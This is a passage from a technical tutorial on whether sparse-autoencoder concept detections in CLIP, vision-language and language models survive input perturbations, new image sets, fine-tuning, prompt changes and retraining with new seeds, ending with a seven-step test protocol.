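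Deleting a unit can fail for the opposite reason. If the later layers output "boat" whenever $x + y$ is above 0.5, removing $x$ leaves a total of 1 and the answer stays the same, even though the model uses $x$. Only removing both coordinates reveals that the model depends on them.

An intervention that changes the intended output may also change outputs it should leave alone. *SAEBench* includes a test for this, called RAVEL, in which researchers transfer some of the unit activations for "Tokyo" to "Paris" in a language model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the others stay the same. For a "boat" unit, the equivalent would be to raise its activation on photographs of empty lakes, then check whether the model starts to mention a boat and still describes the water,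 the shore and the weather as it did before.

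## Do detections survive changes in the input, the data and the training run?

A "boat" unit that passes every test described so far has passed them on one collection of photographs, with one prompt and one trained SAE. Users will eventually apply it to a blurred photograph, a sketch or a different prompt, or retrain the SAE.

### Four changes and four measures

| What changes | What to measure |
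|---|---|
| A small detail of the image or text | Share of detections that flip, overlap of active units |
| The kind of image | Loss of F1 at an unchanged threshold |
| The prompt, with the same image | Change in the score, share of detections that flip |
| The training run | Share of units that reappear |

The flip rate, which is the share of answers that change, can be low even when a readout no longer detects a concept at all. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a boat and blurring makes the readout miss all ten, only 1 per cent of its answers have changed. Lost detections and new false alarms should therefore be counted separately. F1 also depends on how common the concept is, so the concept should be equally common in the old and new test sets.

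The overlap of active units compares whole SAE codes. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest units for an embedding $z$, and $z'$ is the embedding after the change, the overlap is

$$\frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

The overlap between the units kept before and after a change can fall even when the activations barely move. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the three units with the highest activations, and the encoder gives 0.90 for "dog", 0.50 for "grass", 0.35 for "leash" and 0.34 for "collar". If the last two values swap, "collar" replaces "leash" and the overlap drops to 0.67, although no value moved by more than 0.01 and the detections of the dog and the grass are unaffected.

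### Finding the part that failed

When F1 drops, either the readout no longer suits the embeddings or the embeddings no longer contain the concept. Two repairs help to tell these apart. One keeps the unit and retunes only its threshold on labelled examples of the new kind, and the other trains a new linear probe on the new embeddings.

Suppose a "boat" probe has an F1 of 0.80 on photographs and 0.45 on sketches. A new threshold raises the F1 on sketches to 0.62, so about half the loss came from a shift in the scores. A new probe trained on sketches reaches 0.78, so the old direction was wrong for sketches, but the embeddings still contained nearly all the information needed to find a boat. If the new probe had reached only 0.50 despite plenty of training sketches, the more likely explanation would be that the model doesn't represent sketched boats in a form a linear probe can read.

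When an image is changed, its embedding moves from $z$ to $z'$, and its score on a concept vector $v$ of length 1 changes by $v \cdot (z' - z)$. The size of this change can't exceed the distance between the two embeddings, so if the score falls by 0.3, the embedding has moved by at least 0.3. This bound doesn't hold for TopK units, because a unit can switch off when another unit's encoder value rises above its own, even if its own value stays the same.

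### Small changes to the input

The most systematic test of small changes used text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested ready-made SAEs for three language models on four collections of short texts. They changed one token (a word or part of a word) in each text, choosing the change to disturb the SAE as much as possible.

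One such change typically left only 20 to 30 per cent of the originally active units still active. A change meant to imitate an unrelated text nearly doubled the number of units the two texts shared. Changes aimed at individual units switched more than 60 per cent of them, and about 90 per cent when the aim was to turn a unit off. They consistently failed only on the units with the lowest activations, many of which were probably dead.

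Li and colleagues tested whether the language model's representation of the text had changed by training linear probes for one broad topic per collection, such as whether a news headline was about business. Across the twelve combinations of model and collection, the share of texts in which the probe missed the topic rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The probes could still detect the topic, which suggests that the weakness lies in the SAE.

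That control is coarser than the units it is meant to check. A headline can lose the word that activated a unit for "airlines" and still be about business, in which case the unit should switch off. The team also reported only missed topics, so a probe that had started to label every headline as business would have passed.

Ordinary rewording had less effect. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, 66 to 73 per cent of the active units stayed the same. None of the individually chosen units, which were the strongest and weakest for each text, switched on or off. The units that changed were therefore probably weakly active ones near the cutoff, like "leash" and "collar" above. With a detection threshold well above zero, many of these changes would not affect the detections.

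This evidence is all from text, and the percentages don't apply to images, because replacing a word is a sudden change, whereas a photograph can become slightly darker. For CLIP, the closest evidence is the rate of unwanted flips, which is 21 per cent in synCUB and 12 per cent in synCOCO. The rates could be much lower for a harmless crop and a threshold above zero.

Preliminary tests on CLIP suggest that input changes can also alter the embedding itself. Small changes to a picture of a lemon, chosen so that a CLIP-based classifier would call it a tomato, lowered the "ovaloid" score and raised the "sphere" score for probes on CLIP's last layer. The "sphere" scores on the first and middle layers barely changed. In this case the readout reproduced CLIP's mistake. But the tests covered only a few pictures of fruit, and a "sphere" probe trained on fruit may have learned to detect tomatoes instead,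 so the results can't be used to estimate how often CLIP readouts flip.

### Familiar attributes on unfamiliar birds

A new collection of images usually differs from the old one in many ways. *SUB* differs mainly in one way, because it gives known birds an attribute that their species doesn't have. Its 38,400 generated pictures cover 33 species and 768 combinations of species and attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

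An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The team therefore generated two pictures side by side, one of a blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown, and tied them together in the early steps wherever they were similar. They kept only the blue jay picture. A vision-language model and human reviewers then filtered the results.

The team tested concept bottleneck models, the classifiers that predict labelled concepts before they choose a class. The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it still reported the one that was gone, in per cent:

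| Model | New attribute found | Old attribute still reported | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, parts trained separately | 40.8 | 48.4 | 96.7 |
| Standard, parts trained together | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.9 |
| One network per concept | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 12.8 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | 82.5 |

The standard models reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. They had learned from labels that were identical for every bird of a species, so they could get nearly every attribute right by recognising the species. This also explains how they could beat people on ordinary photographs. The 82.5 per cent for people is how often the labels for single photographs agreed with the majority label for the species.

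Both columns matter because a model that almost always outputs "absent", as in the third row, never reports the old attribute but also almost never detects the new one.

CLIP had no training on these labels, but it made a milder version of the same mistake. It compared the image embedding with text vectors to choose either "none" or one attribute from a group, such as crown colours. CLIP ViT-L/14 picked the right attribute for 45.5 per cent of the pictures, where chance was 9.3 per cent, and the old one for 26.8 per cent. People picked the right attribute for 92.4 per cent and the old one for 2.7 per cent. Each question had about eleven options, and CLIP's other wrong answers made up 27.7 per cent, or around 3 per cent per option. CLIP therefore picked the old attribute roughly eight times as often as a typical wrong answer. The best of the six models tested, EVA-CLIP, picked the right attribute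 for 46.8 per cent of the pictures.

These results don't settle whether CLIP fails to encode the yellow crown. The test used raw cosines, which are higher for some words regardless of the image, and no trained probe. A fairer test would be to train a "yellow crown" probe on the altered pictures of some species and test it on others. If the probe worked, the problem would be in the text vectors. CLIP only had to rank the options, so the test didn't measure F1 at a fixed threshold.

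The pictures' generated style is probably not the main cause of the errors. The team chose the 33 species because a classifier trained on real photographs had identified the species correctly in all 20 generated pictures of each. That check did not test attributes, so generated pictures of blue jays with their normal blue crowns would still be a useful control.

### When CLIP itself changes

Companies and researchers often fine-tune CLIP, training it further for one task. An SAE made for the original model may then no longer fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse the fit becomes. They trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 units on the embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/16, froze it, and applied it to versions of CLIP that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet.

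| Version of CLIP | Similarity of geometry (CKA) | Unexplained variance | Overlap of active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on any change in the embedding | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Penalty based on SAE units (SAE-FT) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE did worse than simply guessing the mean embedding. It kept 16 units active per image, of which only about three to five were the same as before. (The lower figure applies if the overlap is a share of 16, the higher one if it is a share of all units active in either version.)

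CKA compares the pattern of similarities among images, and rotating or rescaling all the embeddings doesn't change it. A pure rotation would have kept CKA at 1, even though it would have ruined the SAE. The fall to 0.40 therefore shows that fine-tuning changed which images lie close together.

Most of the information probably survived fine-tuning in a form that the old SAE couldn't detect, although Morelli and colleagues describe the low overlap as the erasure of about 80 per cent of the concepts. In their own comparison using CLIP's original text vectors, average accuracy on four other image collections fell only from 86.7 to 83.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that had lost that many concepts would probably do much worse. New probes on the fine-tuned embeddings would measure how much information survived.

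Their remedy, SAE-FT, keeps the old units usable. During fine-tuning it penalises any unit that is active now but was inactive in the original model:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} (1 - m_k)\,|s_k|$$

Here $p$ is the number of units, $s_k$ is the new activation of unit $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the unit was active before and 0 if it wasn't. A second term penalizes changes in the embedding that the SAE can't represent. The model can still strengthen or weaken units that were already active. For a picture of a pirate ship that the original model had classified as a schooner, the "pirate ship" unit became stronger than the "schooner" unit, and both stayed active.

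A fixed detection threshold may fail even after such training, because the strengths have changed. The overlap of 0.78 is also optimistic, because the same SAE was used for both the penalty and the measurement. An SAE trained from another seed would give a more independent check.

SAE-FT was about as accurate as the simple penalty on any change. It reached 82.9 per cent on ImageNet and an average of 64.6 per cent on four harder variants of it, against 82.8 and 64.5 for the simple penalty. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether someone wants to keep using the old units. SAE-FT's accuracy on the hardest variant fell from 52.6 per cent to between 46.3 and 48.6 when the SAE had a different dictionary size or number of active units and the penalties were not retuned.

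### The same picture with a different question

In a conversational model, a detection can change even when the image and the model stay the same. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed a prompt before the image in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. The prompt can then affect the image tokens as they pass through the layers of the language model. This can't happen in models that always put the image first, because later words can't affect the image tokens. The prompt also doesn't change the output of a separate image encoder, since it comes in only after the image has been encoded.

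Song and colleagues used pictures of two or three simple coloured shapes. For each colour and shape, they made a difference-of-means concept vector without a prompt, then measured how prompts changed the scores.

Asking Qwen to focus on shape raised the scores for each object's own shape much more than those for its colour, and asking about colour did the reverse. Prompts that named no attribute also had an effect. When two objects overlapped and the prompt asked for the one in front, the scores for that object's colour and shape rose. Scores for colours and shapes that weren't in the picture stayed close to zero, so the prompt did not raise all the scores.

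The prompt also affected whether a linear probe on the image tokens could distinguish the relevant object from the others. With a question such as "What object is left of the blue square?", the probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers. With no prompt, or with a plain description of the picture, it was at chance in every layer.

This mark affected the answers. The team averaged the difference between an object's tokens when the question was about it and when it wasn't, then added that vector to a different object's tokens. This changed the answer as intended about 60 per cent of the time in counting questions and nearly always in the other tasks. Random vectors of the same length did this less often. The vectors from simple drawings also worked on 100 filtered photographs from COCO.

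The evidence that the model uses the stronger colour and shape scores is less direct. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens from some layer onwards, the model became less confident in the right answer. But freezing stops every later update to those tokens, so the loss of updates unrelated to colour and shape could explain the drop in confidence.

A detection threshold tuned with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. The experiments report changes in scores but not F1, so it is unknown how many detections would flip, and they covered only colour and shape. To find out what is in a picture, one can avoid the problem by reading the image encoder's output or by using the same neutral prompt for tuning and testing. With a neutral prompt, the score still reflects how the model represents the picture under that prompt.

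### The same data with a different seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on language models with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the units of the two SAEs one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. A unit counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

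The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 units on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent of their 131,072 units on Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries and more active units lowered the percentage, while longer training raised it. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared a larger percentage of their units than TopK SAEs. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared one Pythia SAE with eight others, about 35 per cent of its units had no match in any of them.

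Some of these unmatched units had clear meanings. One responded to definite articles and similar words in formal and legal writing, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for how well it predicted the unit's activity. The closest unit in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A concept with no unit in one SAE may therefore have a good one in another.

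In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tracked single units across many more runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a matching unit, defined as one whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original. They called a unit stable if this share was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. Most units fell near one of these extremes, and the average share was about 75 per cent. The difference from the 42 per cent for Pythia can't be attributed to the models alone, because the GPT-2 dictionary was half the size and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

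| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active units | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU is the most stable but explains the least variance. When TopK and JumpReLU both explain 90.2 per cent of the variance, JumpReLU has more stable units but also keeps more units active. Training TopK on ten times the usual amount of data still left about 8 per cent of its units unstable.

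Unstable units have less effect on the model on average. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Unstable units were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. This is a problem for detecting rare concepts, because rarely active units are the most likely to be missing from the next training run.

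Many unstable units seem to be different ways of describing the same subspace. Suppose part of the embedding varies within a plane. One SAE may cover the plane with three units pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with units at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane, but the closest units from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none counts as found again. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable units from different runs lay in largely the same subspace. They also reproduced the effect with artificial data, where features confined to a plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs and the others in nearly all.

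Checking whether units reappear can also expose units that only look meaningful. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable units fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the units could still score well.

A tested detector can still be reliable in use even if it depends on the training seed. An SAE's weights don't change after training, so a "dog" unit with a good F1 today will have the same F1 tomorrow on the same kind of images. But seed dependence undermines inferences from the unit to the model. Finding a unit for huskies in an SAE doesn't imply that CLIP has a separate husky direction.

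### Tying the units to the data

Vision models seem to have much the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four seeds, matched the units one to one, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.54. They suggest that roughly half of the concepts stay and half are replaced when the seed changes. The average alone can't show this, because it would also be 0.54 if every unit matched its partner at 0.54. But their interpretation is plausible, because most units in the language-model results match either well or hardly at all.

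Their remedy restricts where decoder vectors can point. They first reduce the training embeddings to 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. Each decoder vector has to be a weighted average of these centres, apart from a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the decoder vectors. Each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ holds the corrections, whose size has a fixed limit. Without the corrections, no decoder vector could reach the more extreme embeddings beyond the cluster centres. RA-SAE is the version with corrections.

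| SAE on DINOv2 | Stability | Variance explained | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.838 |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.560 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 |

Stability rises from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance falls by only 0.2 percentage points. But coherence, usually defined as the highest cosine between two vectors in the same dictionary, also rises. If many vectors in a dictionary are similar, each will have a close match in the next run whether or not the same concept is there. A useful control would compare each vector with its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary. A stability of 0.93 is strong evidence that the same concepts recur if that neighbour typically has a cosine of 0.3, but weak evidence if the cosine is typically 0.9.

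The starting point may also help runs agree. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, every dictionary starts as the first cluster centres. Runs that share cluster centres would then start from identical decoder vectors, whereas changing the seed normally changes the starting vectors. Computing new clusters for each run would make the test stricter.

There is some evidence that the restricted units also detect better. The team made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and trained SAEs with one unit for each object in the set. They then chose the best unit and threshold for each object. With SigLIP embeddings, average accuracy was 82.9 per cent for TopK and 95.9 per cent for RA-SAE. Always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 per cent, depending on the number of objects in the set, so the TopK accuracy overstates how much its units had learned. The team appears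 to have chosen the units and thresholds on the same images it used for scoring, which would raise the accuracy of both methods.

Another option is to train several SAEs and combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the units from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the units that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They tested the method on GPT-2, and it requires several training runs instead of one.

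### A test protocol

1. Fix the model, the SAE's weights, the unit, the aggregation, the threshold and the prompt. Measure recall, false alarms and F1 on labelled test images that played no part in choosing any of them.
2. Make small changes that leave the concept visible, such as a slight crop, stronger compression or a change in brightness. Count lost detections and new false alarms separately, and note how far each original score was from the threshold.
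3. Collect images in which the concept appears without its usual company, and the usual company without the concept. Keep the base rate the same as in step 1, leave the threshold alone, and report the loss of F1.
4. If the readout uses layers that the prompt can affect, run the same images with a neutral prompt, one that asks about the concept and one that asks about something else.
5. Train the SAE with at least three new seeds, and new cluster centres if it uses them. Choose the unit again by the same procedure each time, and report the range of F1 as well as the share of units that reappear.
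6. After fine-tuning the model, repeat steps 1 to 4 before trusting any old unit.
7. Wherever F1 falls, tune the threshold again, then train a new probe, using separate images for the final score. If neither restores F1, look for the fault in the embedding.
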